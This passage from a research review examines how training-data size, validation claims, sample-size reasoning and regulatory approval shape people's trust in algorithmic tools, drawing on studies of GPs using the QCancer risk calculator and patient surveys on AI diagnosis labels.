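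More cases do not help if they come from the wrong population. Suppose a tool is right for 95% of patients under 65 and 75% of older patients. Its developers test it on 10,000 patients, 90% of them under 65, and find an accuracy of 93%, with a confidence interval of 92.5% to 93.5%. In a clinic where 80% of patients are 65 or older, the tool will be right only 79% of the time. Testing it on a million patients with the original mix of ages would narrow the interval, but the estimate would stay near 93%.

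### Data size as a reason for trust

Users sometimes bring up the amount of data themselves. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of what ordinary users want to know about AI systems, most participants asked for a system's performance on test data, and some also said the size of its dataset was a reason to trust it. One participant would trust an algorithm's estimate of house prices because it was "just based on data".

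Professionals can reason in a similar way. Tahtali, Snijders and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Trust in Podiatrists’ Preference for AI in Supportive Roles*, interviewed nine Dutch podiatrists about adding AI to an app through which people with diabetes send in photographs of their feet. One said, "if you've only input three things into it, I won't trust it", but thought that a system with 300,000 inputs would at some point know better. That is sensible, but a real choice might be between 30,000 photographs and 300,000, where the larger number may add little. In a later focus group, another podiatrist wanted the training photographs to be diverse and to include poor ones. This matters because patients send in bad photographs, and the size of the collection does not show whether it contains any.

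### Following advice based on "thousands" of records

People may say that data would make them trust an algorithm but not act accordingly. *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms* (Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, 2019) reports a series of experiments on forecasts of political events and of reoffending. People trusted algorithms a good deal compared with other sources of advice, even when they knew very little about the algorithm or had read that humans did the task just as well.

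Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) later ran a similar experiment on reoffending, reported in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*, with 1,019 Americans who had experience in policing or law. About 42% were lawyers or law students, 31% were paralegals, 29% had worked in law enforcement and 3% were judges, with some in more than one group. Each participant read short profiles of eight real defendants from Florida, listing their age, sex, current charge and previous record, and estimated the chance that each defendant would commit another felony within two years. Participants then saw a forecast and could revise their estimates.

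Everyone received the same forecasts, but the researchers varied the stated source. Some people read that the advice came from a survey of 286 people like themselves, and others that it came from a judge with more than ten years' experience. The rest read that it came from an algorithm that computer scientists and criminal justice researchers had developed from "thousands of past defendant records". The researchers measured how much weight people gave to each source and compared the results with those from the earlier national sample.

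| | National sample | Police and legal professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the advice less than half the weight | 72% | 79% |
| Extra weight for the judge over the survey | about 7% | about 12% |
| Extra weight for the algorithm over the judge | 6% | 6% |

In both groups, most people stayed closer to their own first estimate than to the advice, as people usually do with human advisers, but they followed the algorithm slightly more than the judge. Among the professionals, this difference was statistically significant when measured by the weight of advice. On a cruder measure, the distance between the final forecast and the advice, the difference was about one percentage point and could have been due to chance.

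The survey of 286 people, a source with no credentials, got the least weight but may have deserved more, because averaging many independent guesses cancels out much of their error. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, in which online volunteers predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use for this purpose.

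When asked to explain themselves, many of the professionals were sceptical of algorithms. One wrote, "What data base? How did they create it?" Another thought algorithms unreliable for human behaviour but changed every forecast to match the algorithm's. Others wrote that they trusted the algorithm but gave it less weight than average, or none. These examples do not show how often the professionals' comments differed from their behaviour. Across all the comments, the professionals were slightly more positive about the algorithm than about the judge or the survey. But when the researchers asked at the end about the growing use of algorithms in bail and sentencing, negative comments outweighed positive ones. People may object to a practice in general and still find a particular piece of advice useful.

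How readily the same professionals followed an algorithm also varied with the task. They supported a search warrant about 5% more strongly when a face-recognition program had identified the suspect than when an anonymous informant had, and no more strongly than when an eyewitness had. In a sentencing case, they read a recommendation of two years, although state guidelines suggested 5 to 15. They followed it less closely when it came from an algorithm or a judge than from a probation officer.

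Only the reoffending experiment mentioned thousands of records, and it was also the only one in which the algorithm had any lead over a judge. The data may have persuaded people, but the task was also different, and the same sentence mentioned expert developers and statistical analysis. Because the number of records never changed, it is unknown whether "hundreds" or "millions" would have altered the result.

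### Choosing between two algorithms

Kennedy and Waggoner tested the number of records in a survey of 661 Americans, whom they recruited through Mechanical Turk in January 2019. Waggoner, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Big Data and Trust in Public Policy Automation*, used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate the effect of each feature. Respondents saw descriptions of two algorithms that a judge might use in sentencing, and chose the one they preferred. The descriptions differed in six ways:

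- the number of defendant records in the training data, from 1,000 to 1,000,000
- the number of facts about each defendant that the algorithm used, from 2 to 137
- the role of humans
- the place where the data came from
- who had designed the algorithm
- whether its code was open to inspection

The number of records and the number of facts had the strongest effects on people's choices. The article shows the sizes of these effects only in graphs. If a feature made no difference, people would choose the algorithms that had it half the time. People chose algorithms trained on 500,000 or 1,000,000 records more often than that, but not those trained on 100,000 records, which is a large sample for many purposes.

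Waggoner and colleagues had also asked respondents to rank the six features by importance. More than 200 put the size of the training data first, the most for any feature, and the number of facts about each defendant came second. The amount of data became important to respondents once they saw it on a list. When they had earlier defined an algorithm in their own words, most wrote about sets of rules and calculations, with no consistent mention of data.

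People may rank features by what they think ought to matter, so the researchers ran one more test. For each of several algorithms, respondents had 15 seconds to click boxes that revealed its features, and then decided whether they would support its use in their state. Only 231 people completed this part. They kept the box showing the training data size open longest, but the differences were small, and most people seem to have clicked at random or in the order the boxes appeared on the screen. If respondents had a firm rule that more data is better, they should have looked for the number of records first.

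Waggoner and colleagues interpret the preference for large numbers as a rule of thumb, which they call the "big-data-effect". They acknowledge that their questions had no correct answers. The rule was not necessarily a bad one here, because the descriptions did not include accuracy, and an algorithm trained on more records is likely to be at least as good as an otherwise identical one trained on fewer. The preference for more facts about each defendant is harder to defend, because Dressel and Farid also found that an algorithm using two facts did as well as COMPAS with 137.

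Preferring more records would be a mistake if people gave up something more valuable to get them. In the invented table above, going from 1,000 to 64,000 records prevents 35 wrong predictions per 1,000 defendants, while going from 64,000 to a million prevents about 4 more. Someone who accepts secret code, for example, to get the second improvement has probably made a poor exchange. More arrest records can also make an algorithm reproduce bias in policing more exactly. Waggoner and colleagues warn that if police arrest members of one race more readily, an algorithm trained to predict arrests will carry that bias into its predictions.

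Training size may also have mattered so much because it was the listed feature closest to a measure of quality. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception* describes two conjoint studies in which more than 3,000 Germans compared algorithms for policing and health care. The features in these studies included effectiveness, and people were willing to give up transparency and public involvement for small improvements in it. An experiment that stated both accuracy and training size could show whether people still care about training size once they know how accurate the tool is.

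Mentioning an algorithm's data can affect people's preferences even without saying how much data there is. Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, asked representative samples in six countries whether a human or an algorithm should make ten decisions, most of which involved serious risks. A strong majority preferred the human. A brief account of the data behind the algorithm reduced that majority by 11 percentage points, while a brief account of the human's expertise increased it by 3. When people read both accounts, the majority shrank by 8 points. Participants chose who should decide, so their answers may not predict how people use a tool that only gives advice.

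No experiment seems to have varied the number of training cases while professionals used a tool's advice to make decisions. Waggoner and colleagues varied the number but gave people no advice to follow. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues did give professionals advice, with the same description of the data throughout. The description of the cancer calculator in the next section mentions 2.5 million patients, but the calculator also came with other credentials, so the effect of that number can't be isolated.

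### Well-labelled data and a biased system

Data quality is harder to quantify than size, but developers can show users examples of the data. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, tested this approach with 430 Americans, mostly white, who tried a supposed AI system for recognising emotions in photographs of faces. All participants read that the system had learned from nearly 10,000 images, which more than 500 volunteers had labelled with emotions such as joy or fear.

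Participants then saw a sample of the labelled images. For some, the labels matched the faces. For others, some happy faces were labelled "sad" and some sad faces "happy". Chen and Sundar also varied the source of the labels. Some participants watched a video of a crowd worker labelling images, and some saw a labelling feature they could not use. Others had the option of labelling three images themselves, and the rest had to do so before continuing. The researchers thought people might trust data more if they had helped to create it.

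Finally, some participants saw the system perform equally well for different racial groups, some saw it favour the majority group, and some did not see it perform at all. Two predictions about the people who saw the bias followed from psychological theory. Good labels might have created a favourable first impression that lasted despite the bias, or disappointment at the bias might have cancelled the labels' benefit.

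People who saw accurate labels rated the training data as more credible, and people who found the data more credible trusted the system more. The link between credibility and trust disappeared among those who saw the system show racial bias. As in the speed-dating experiments, evidence of how the system performed limited the influence of its description.

The link between perceived data credibility and trust is less certain than the effect of the labels. Chen and Sundar assigned the labels at random, but people formed their own opinions of the data, and generally trusting people may have rated both the data and the system highly. The bias was also easy to see in the study. A user who sees one patient at a time may never notice that a tool works worse for one group, and would then keep the favourable impression that good labels created.

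Information about who is in the data could help with that problem. Chen and Sundar cite Anik and Bunt's finding that showing the demographics of the training data can help users identify biases in a system. In a later experiment, patients also cared whether the data were representative. However, the sample of labels in Chen and Sundar's study showed only part of the data, and a developer can make careless labelling look careful by choosing which images to show.

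### Whether people read sample sizes correctly

Respondents in the conjoint experiment clearly noticed the number of records. But psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often ignore sample size when they judge how much to believe a result. The best-known demonstration is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's hospital problem. A town has a large hospital with about 45 births a day and a small one with about 15. About half of all babies are boys, but the share varies from day to day. Tversky and Kahneman asked people which hospital would record more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies were boys.

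The answer is the small hospital, because chance has more effect on small samples. It should have about 55 such days a year, compared with about 25 for the large one. Of the 95 students who answered, 53 thought the two hospitals would have about the same number, 21 chose the large hospital, and only 21 correctly chose the small one.

A user makes the same mistake by treating 90% accuracy on 100 test cases as equal to 90% on 10,000. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, discuss this mistake in how people judge rules that algorithms extract from data. In their example, one rule predicts that a film will get good ratings if it is in English and came out in 2006, and is right 80% of the time. Another uses the year and the director, and is right 90% of the time, but is based on only a tenth as much data. People tend to prefer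 the 90% rule because they give too much weight to the percentage and too little to the number of cases. Kliegr and colleagues note that even psychologists who know statistics show this bias.

If the 80% rule was right for 80 of 100 films and the 90% rule for 9 of 10, the 95% confidence intervals for their accuracy are roughly 71% to 87% and 60% to 98%, using a formula suited to small samples. The 90% rule could therefore easily be the less accurate of the two.

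These findings can be reconciled with the conjoint experiment. Its respondents saw two numbers of records side by side, without an accuracy figure, so they could easily see which was larger. A doctor usually sees a description of only one tool, and an accuracy percentage in it may draw attention away from the number of cases. Training size may therefore matter less in ordinary use than the conjoint experiment suggests, although nobody has tested this directly.

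People who pay attention to sample size can still misjudge it. In 1979 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel reported that people judge a sample partly by the share of the population it covers. For random samples this is nearly always a mistake. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points in both a country of 50 million and a town of 50,000, although it covers 0.002% of the country and 2% of the town. Someone who judges by share would place too much confidence in a tool built from most of the patients at one small clinic, and too little in one built from a small random sample of a whole country.

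The intuition has some merit when the sample is not random, as is common with medical and court records. A register that covers 5% of a country's population might leave out many of its old people or minorities, but one that covers nearly everyone cannot. The benefit comes from who is in the data, so it may not extend to patients in another country.

Giving results as counts instead of percentages could help. Psychologists have found that people make fewer errors with counts, so Kliegr and colleagues suggest writing that a rule was right for 80 of the 100 films it applied to. Readers are less likely to overlook the sample size or the result when both are in the same phrase. This advice comes from general research on judgement, which Kliegr and colleagues say still needs testing with machine learning. Similar wording had mixed results in Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews. For a medical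 tool, the equivalent would give the number of patients tested and where they came from, for example "right for 900 of 1,000 patients at four hospitals that supplied no training data".

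## A full set of credentials: family doctors and a cancer risk calculator

Real tools often come with several credibility cues at once. In 2020 three researchers at Imperial College London gave some family doctors a description of a cancer risk calculator, including its very large training sample, successful validation and high performance figure. They wanted to test whether these doctors would follow the calculator more closely than doctors who did not read the description. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) reports how the doctors' risk estimates changed. *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022) covers the same doctors' decisions about sending patients to a specialist.

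The calculator was QCancer, which uses a patient's age, habits, medical history and symptoms to estimate the chance of an undiagnosed cancer. Some British practices have it in their patient-record software, but doctors seldom use such tools. Of the 157 doctors in the experiment, 47 said their practice had a cancer risk calculator, and 19 of those 47 never used it.

### Twenty patients, judged twice

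The doctors were general practitioners (GPs) in England with an average of 14 years' experience. They read online descriptions of 20 invented patients, ten in one session and ten at least a day later. The patients had symptoms of, or risk factors for, colorectal (bowel) cancer, such as rectal bleeding, weight loss or anaemia. Their QCancer risk scores ranged from 0.6% to 57%.

For each patient, the doctors estimated how many out of 100 similar people would have the cancer, and gave a range around that estimate. They also rated how likely they were to make an urgent referral, which gets a patient to a specialist within two weeks. They then saw the description again with the algorithm's estimate and could revise their answers. They had to retype even the answers they wanted to keep, so keeping an answer saved no effort.

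The researchers never named the calculator. They randomly assigned 80 of the doctors to read about it before each session. The description made four points:

- The algorithm is meant to support referral decisions, not to determine them.
- It comes from a study of 2.5 million patients in the UK.
- Its estimate is the number of people out of 100, with the same risk factors and symptoms, who are likely to have colorectal cancer.
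- In a validation study on another large group of patients, it "discriminated correctly between cancer and non-cancer patients approximately 90% of the time".

Six GPs read an early draft of the description, and some of them asked for more information about how the researchers behind the algorithm had validated it. In the main experiment, 77 doctors read no description, just as GPs in practice do not routinely receive such information about the algorithms in their software.

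### How far the doctors moved

The doctors' first estimates were on average 16.5 percentage points away from the algorithm's, usually because they had put the risk too high. After seeing the algorithm's estimate, they moved 10.2 points towards it. Their mean weight of advice, the share of the distance covered, was 0.54, which is lower than 10.2 divided by 16.5 because small and large gaps count equally in the mean. This is twice the 0.27 that Yaniv found among students who saw each other's guesses, and Pálfi and colleagues describe it as one of the highest in the literature.

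The doctors' responses varied widely around the average. They kept their original estimate 29% of the time and fully adopted the algorithm's estimate 27% of the time. They gave the algorithm's estimate a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 only 12% of the time.

The doctors in the 2020 experiment moved their estimates further towards the algorithm's when the gap between the two was larger. According to the curve that Pálfi and colleagues fitted to the data, each extra point of distance added about 0.78 points of movement when the gap was very small and about 0.58 when it was 50 points. Doctors also moved further when they were unsure of their first estimate, and a range 10 points wider went with about 3 points more movement. By contrast, in an earlier study where 15 GPs saw actors playing patients, experienced GPs claimed to ignore a cancer algorithm when it conflicted with their own judgement.

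### The effect of the description

The description had much less influence than the size of the gap or the doctor's own uncertainty.

| Outcome | Difference between informed and uninformed doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the algorithm, allowing for the initial gap | 0.37 percentage points | −1.17 to 1.90 |
| Movement towards the algorithm, ignoring the initial gap | 1.42 percentage points | −0.12 to 2.96 |
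| Attitude to the algorithm afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 0.36 points | 0.01 to 0.70 |

Before running the experiment, Pálfi and colleagues had registered the analysis that allows for the initial gap. Its result of 0.37 points is not statistically significant, which could mean either that the description had no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. To tell these apart, they calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It was 0.326, so the data were about three times as likely if the description had no effect as if it had the kind of effect they expected. By convention, a Bayes factor below one third counts as good evidence of no effect, and 0.326 is only just below that threshold.

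The Bayes factor also depends on what the researchers expected. They allowed for effects of up to about 7 points and assumed that small effects were more likely than large ones. If they had allowed only for effects of up to about 2 points, the same data would give a Bayes factor of roughly 0.85, which is almost no evidence for or against an effect. The experiment therefore makes a large effect unlikely but provides little evidence about a small one.

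In the experiments with human advisers that Bailey and colleagues pooled, people moved a further 11% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description was impressive rather than neutral. If the GPs had responded to the calculator's credentials in the same way, they would have moved only about 1.8 points further (11% of 16.5), which is just inside the interval from −1.17 to 1.90. The comparison is rough, but it means the experiment can't quite rule out the usual effect of good credentials.

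The analysis that ignores the initial gap, which the researchers had not registered, weakly favoured an effect. Its Bayes factor was 1.95 and its p-value was 0.07, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. The two analyses probably differ because the informed doctors started about 1.5 points further from the algorithm and so had further to move. This gap was most likely an accident of the random assignment, since there is no obvious reason why reading the description would make a doctor's first estimates worse. The registered analysis corrects for the gap and deserves more weight.

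### Referrals and attitudes

After seeing the algorithm's estimate, the doctors changed their inclination to refer 26% of the time, but they reversed their decision on whether to refer only 3% of the time. Kostopoulou and colleagues found no sign that the description affected either kind of change.

The direction of the advice mattered more. The odds that doctors would change their referral rating were about three times as high when their first estimate was below the algorithm's as when it was above. Some GPs commented that they took a high estimate from the algorithm seriously but often ignored a low one, to be safe. The share of cases in which doctors were likely to refer fell only from 69% to 68%, although eight of the 20 patients had a risk below 3%.

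The description may have improved how the doctors felt about the algorithm. At the end, all the doctors rated seven statements about it, such as whether its estimates were accurate, helpful or irritating. The informed doctors were 0.36 points more positive on the seven-point scale. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043) and comes from an exploratory analysis of five possible influences, so it could easily be due to chance. If the effect is real, the description made doctors like the algorithm more but did not make them follow it noticeably more.

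### Possible reasons for the weak effect

Pálfi and colleagues found the result surprising, because 72 of the 80 informed doctors had said they would definitely or probably trust the algorithm's estimates. One possible explanation they give is that GPs already thought well of cancer risk calculators, so the description merely confirmed what they believed. But before the experiment, the doctors' attitude to such calculators averaged 5.99 on a scale from 1 to 9, only about one point above the midpoint, which left plenty of room for improvement. The researchers also suggest that GPs may already know how these calculators work and how good they are, but 31% of the doctors had not heard of any in clinical use.

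A weaker version of this explanation is more plausible. Doctors who read nothing about the algorithm may have assumed that university researchers would not show them a poor one. They also saw its estimates for three practice patients before the main experiment, and sensible-looking numbers may have reassured them. To test this, researchers would have to ask uninformed doctors how accurate they thought the algorithm was, or check whether the description had more effect on sceptics. Pálfi and colleagues call for research on the role of prior attitudes.

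Pálfi and colleagues also suggest a possible ceiling effect, in which reliance was already too high for the description to increase it. The doctors saw their own estimate beside the algorithm's, and some may have accepted its figure because they were anxious about being wrong. But reliance was far from its maximum, since the doctors had ignored the advice 29% of the time and Pálfi and colleagues think the best policy was to adopt the algorithm's estimate almost completely. The case descriptions contained only information that QCancer uses, so the doctors knew nothing about a patient's risk that the algorithm had missed.

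The choice of participants may also have hidden an effect. The researchers invited 400 GPs who had taken part in their earlier studies and told them this one was about algorithms. Those who accepted may have been unusually open to algorithmic advice. Kostopoulou and colleagues reply that the £60 payment and a certificate for professional development should have attracted other doctors, and that only 30% of the participants had a calculator at their practice. But a doctor can be interested in a tool without having access to it. If sceptical doctors stayed away, the experiment missed the people with the most room to change their minds, although sceptics might also have distrusted the description of the calculator.

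### What the experiment could not test

The 80 informed doctors all read the same description, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the 2.5 million patients, the validation and the 90% figure. The description also began with a warning that the algorithm was not intended to determine referral decisions. This warning could have encouraged doctors to keep to their own judgement and cancelled some of the effect of the other information.

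The description of the validation mentioned "another large cohort" but left out who had tested the algorithm and whether the patients came from a different place or period. A careful reader therefore could not tell whether this was an independent external validation. Signalling theory predicts that doctors will give more weight to tests by outsiders, but this description gave them little reason to do so.

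The experiment could not reveal over-reliance either, because the researchers never replaced QCancer's real estimate with a bad one. The patients were invented, so none of them had a true diagnosis to compare with the doctors' answers. Kostopoulou and colleagues instead took QCancer's score as the patient's risk and counted a referral decision as appropriate if it followed health service guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which recommend referral at a 3% risk. By this measure, appropriate decisions rose from 63% to 68% after the doctors saw the algorithm's estimates. The measure would count a decision as inappropriate even if the doctor was right to overrule the algorithm.

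The doctors' first estimates were closer to the algorithm's in the second session, when the average gap fell from 17.3 points to 15.7. They had learned how the algorithm weighs symptoms without ever finding out which patients had cancer. This is useful if the algorithm is accurate, but doctors could presumably learn a biased algorithm's weighting in the same way.

It is also unclear whether the description increased trust. The researchers asked only the informed doctors whether they would trust the algorithm, because the others had read nothing about it. Of those asked, 90% said yes, but there is no comparison figure. All the doctors completed the final questionnaire, but it mixed beliefs about accuracy with feelings such as frustration and gratitude.

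A description of the algorithm may matter more in ordinary practice than it did in this study. Participants in the speed-dating experiments learned after 20 cases how well their model had done, which reduced the influence of its stated accuracy. GPs cannot easily check a cancer calculator this way because, as Pálfi and colleagues point out, they see few patients with possible cancer and get too little feedback on them to judge the algorithm's accuracy from experience.

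### What "90% of the time" means

The figure of about 90% in the description is an AUC, the chance that a tool scores a random patient with cancer above a random patient without it. The description accurately added in brackets that the algorithm "produced higher risk estimates for cancer than non-cancer patients", but it didn't mention pairs of patients. A busy doctor could easily conclude that the algorithm is right about 90% of patients, or even that 90% of the patients it flags have cancer.

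QCancer gives a risk rather than a diagnosis, so somebody has to choose the level at which to act. Suppose the scores of patients with and without cancer follow two bell curves of equal width, and the AUC is 0.90. A threshold that catches 80% of the cancers will then also flag about 17% of patients without cancer. If cancer is as rare as the illness in the false-alarm example at the start, the tool will classify about 83% of patients correctly, but nearly all its alarms will be false.

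The AUC also does not measure calibration, which is what a GP most needs to know about a risk estimate. QCancer's estimate of 4% is well calibrated if about 4 in 100 patients who receive it really have cancer. As with the ovarian tumour model described earlier, doubling every estimate would not change the AUC, but it would put patients with a true risk of 2% above NICE's threshold of 3%. The description explained what the estimates were supposed to mean but gave no evidence that they were correct.

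Of the 80 doctors who read the description, 78 said that it made sense to them, but the researchers did not ask how they interpreted the figure. That matters because people may not understand a figure as well as they think. In a later study from the same university, *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) gave 69 medical students QCancer estimates for another type of cancer, with percentages showing how much each symptom or risk factor had contributed. On average, the students rated their understanding between 6 and 7 out of 10. When they then had to pick the correct meaning of the percentages from four options, about 39% chose correctly for the simpler of two kinds of explanation, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. For the more complex kind, they did no better than guessing.

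If some of the GPs did misread the 90% figure, they probably overestimated the algorithm. That should have made them follow it more, which makes the weak effect of the description harder to explain.

Explaining individual estimates did not help either. Rago and colleagues report that in a 2023 follow-up by Pálfi and others, GPs saw a chart of how much each of the patient's features had contributed to the estimate. The chart increased neither their trust in the algorithm nor their use of it. The researchers speculated that the doctors found the charts hard to understand.

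### What else drives a referral

A doctor who fully believes that a patient's risk is 2% still has to decide whether 2% is enough for an urgent referral. GPs differ a good deal in the level of risk at which they refer. The Imperial group had earlier measured how 216 GPs handled possible lung cancer, in *Referral decision making of General Practitioners*, and how 252 GPs handled possible cancers of the upper digestive tract. The studies were about a year apart, and 165 doctors took part in both. Doctors who referred readily in one study tended to do so in the other, although skill at telling which patients needed referral did not carry over.

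Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025), in *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, investigated where this readiness comes from. They recruited 200 GPs who had not taken part in the 2020 experiment, and each judged nine of the colorectal cases before and after seeing QCancer's estimate. All of them read the same description of the algorithm as the 2020 participants, so the study gives no new evidence about the effect of credentials.

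The algorithm again had a modest influence. The doctors kept their referral rating 75% of the time, and when they changed it, they more often became less inclined to refer. After the last case, they rated the benefits and harms of urgent referral at each level of risk for patients, for the health service or society, and for themselves or their practice. The benefit they saw for patients best predicted how inclined they were to refer. For each step up on a four-point scale of benefit to patients, their inclination to refer rose by 0.30 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.18 for benefit to the health service or society. Kostopoulou and colleagues found no evidence that benefits or harms to the doctors affected their inclination to refer.

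Doctors were also more willing to refer if they thought missing a cancer was much worse than referring a healthy patient. These are correlations, and the doctors gave their opinions after judging the cases, so some may have adjusted what they said to fit the decisions they had just made.

The researchers also asked the doctors how many people without cancer they would accept referring to find one cancer. The median answer was 33, which matches NICE's threshold of 3% almost exactly. But 34 of the 200 doctors would accept 90 or more, which implies a threshold of about 1%. These answers did not reliably predict how the doctors had handled the nine cases, perhaps because people do not naturally think about referrals in such exact numbers. The doctors' views on benefits and harms did predict their decisions, and seeing the algorithm's estimate did not detectably weaken that link. A GP who thinks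 a 1% risk is enough will refer a patient whose estimated risk is 2%, however well researchers have validated the calculator.

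## Regulatory approval and certificates: experiments with patients and investors

The family doctors read about the calculator's validation and performance, but not about regulatory approval. Patients need that cue more than doctors do, because they can seldom tell whether a diagnosis is sensible. Savers who invest through an automated adviser are in a similar position. Both groups can at least ask whether somebody competent has checked the tool. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks medical devices, and hospitals and private inspection companies can also issue certificates.

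### Two visits about a rash

*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment that measured how much approval matters to patients. The experiment asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In the scenario, they visit a clinic where a booth photographs the rash and an AI model gives a first diagnosis. Respondents compared six pairs of visits, all at the same cost. They chose one visit from each pair and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis. This produced 36,000 observations, 12 per person.

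The researchers randomly varied six features of the visits: the AI's performance, the presence of a clinician, the training data, FDA approval, certification by the Mayo Clinic (a famous American hospital group) and certification by the local hospital. They then calculated how much more often people chose visits with each version of a feature than visits with its baseline version, averaging over the other features.

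| Feature of the visit | Baseline | Change in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 points |
| AI about as good as a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 points |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | Worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 points |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 points |
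| Representative training data | No information about the data | +11.9 points |
| FDA approval | No approval | +11.1 points |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No certification | +11.1 points |
| Local hospital certification | No certification | +7.8 points |
| Training data disproportionately white, male and wealthy | No information about the data | No detectable change |

People had to choose one visit from each pair, so they chose the average visit half the time. An effect of 11.1 points means they chose visits with FDA approval about 55.5% of the time and visits without it about 44.5%. Trust ratings followed almost the same pattern as choices. The one notable exception was that an AI as good as a general practitioner raised trust more than a clinician's presence did, although the two affected choices about equally.

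Bracic and colleagues point out that above-specialist performance mattered nearly three times as much as FDA approval. That ratio uses an AI worse than a general practitioner as its baseline, which few clinics would knowingly buy. The difference between an AI as good as a general practitioner and one better than a specialist is 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1), only slightly more than the effect of approval. The difference between an AI as good as a general practitioner and one as good as a specialist is 5.7 points, about half the effect of approval.

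Approval had this effect even though respondents already knew the AI's claimed performance. They may have taken approval as evidence that the claim was true, or as a sign that the AI was safe. A patient who hears only that a tool has FDA approval might also infer that it is accurate, so approval could affect that patient more than it affected the survey respondents.

The result for biased training data is harder to interpret. People were no less likely to choose an AI trained on disproportionately white, male and wealthy patients than one whose developers disclosed nothing about the data, even though AI systems can be less accurate at assessing rashes on some skin tones than on others. They may have assumed the worst about undisclosed data, as signalling theory would predict, because developers with representative data would benefit from disclosing it. Or they may not have seen why skewed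 data could harm them. About 62% of the respondents were white and may have expected the bias not to affect them, but women's preferences did not differ significantly from men's, so self-interest is at best a partial explanation.

Local certification had the smallest effect of the three, although Bracic and colleagues think it may be the most relevant to an individual patient. A local check can show that the AI works in the patient's own hospital. People seem to have responded more to the certifier's fame than to how closely its test matched their own situation.

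### Labels in pairs and labels alone

Approval came out higher in a second experiment. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, 2026) tested labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. The 340 participants were US adults who had seen a doctor within the past three years. They compared 16 pairs of labels and picked the device they would trust more and the one they would be more likely to use. They also rated four labels one at a time.

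The labels varied in eight ways, and the table below shows six of them. In the last two columns, a positive figure means higher odds of a more favourable rating, and "unclear" means chance could explain the difference.

| Information on the label | Chance of being the more trusted of two devices | Odds of trusting the results, label seen alone | Odds of wanting to use the device, label seen alone |
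|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval mentioned | +19.3 points | Unclear | +73% |
| High rather than low performance | +16.6 points | +48% | +59% |
| Oversight by a health professional mentioned | +15.5 points | Unclear | +47% |
| Added value over usual care mentioned | +14.1 points | Unclear | Unclear |
| Expert endorsement mentioned | +7.3 points | +30% | Unclear |
| External rather than internal validation | +2.8 points | Unclear | Unclear |

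The other two features were privacy and safety management. Letting patients opt in to data sharing, instead of requiring them to opt out, raised trust by 9 points in the paired comparisons. It made no difference whether the developer promised to look for faults proactively or to deal with them as they arose.

Approval had a larger effect than performance in this experiment but a much smaller one in the survey about the rash. Zhu compared high performance with low, while Bracic and colleagues used four levels, from worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist. Zhu's participants were also more educated, with about 78% holding at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 38% of the survey's respondents.

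The effect of approval may depend on health literacy (skill in reading medical information), since approval raised trust by 25 points among participants with high literacy and by 14 among those with low literacy. If approval were just a shortcut for people who cannot judge a tool, its effect should be larger in the low-literacy group. Stated performance also had a larger effect in the high-literacy group (22 points versus 11), so these participants may simply have read the labels more carefully.

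External validation made little difference when people compared two labels and no detectable difference when they saw one label at a time. The study compared two kinds of testing, so it does not show that people would accept an untested device. Zhu suggests that the distinction is too abstract for most patients, and that words such as "tested and evaluated" reassured them regardless of who had done the testing. Participants had also read that their own health care provider recommended the device, which may have given them little reason to worry about validation.

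### Why choices between lists can mislead

Mentioning added value raised trust by 14 points when people compared two labels, but had no clear effect when they saw one label alone. The analysis of single labels adjusted for how credible people found them, and since mentioning added value made a label more credible, the adjustment may have removed some of its effect. Comparing two labels also makes it easy to notice that one of them leaves out added value, while a person who sees only that label may never think of it. Zhu points out that patients usually consider one device at a time, which makes the single-label result the better guide to practice.

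In the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, Bracic argues that conjoint experiments have the advantage of recording choices rather than general opinions about what matters. Having to choose makes it harder for people to claim that everything is important. But the choices were hypothetical, and the survey showed respondents all six features each time. Bracic and colleagues acknowledge that patients rarely receive such information in real clinics. If only one patient in ten learned that a tool had FDA approval, and approval affected those patients as it did in the survey, the average effect on all patients would be about 1 point instead of 11.

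The measured importance of a feature also depends on the range of values that researchers choose for it. Suppose that every extra 10 points of accuracy raises the chance that people choose a tool by 5 percentage points, and that approval raises it by 10. If a survey lists accuracies from 60% to 100%, accuracy changes the chance by up to 20 points and looks twice as important as approval. If the survey lists only accuracies from 85% to 95%, accuracy changes it by at most 5 points and looks half as important as approval, even though people's preferences are the same.

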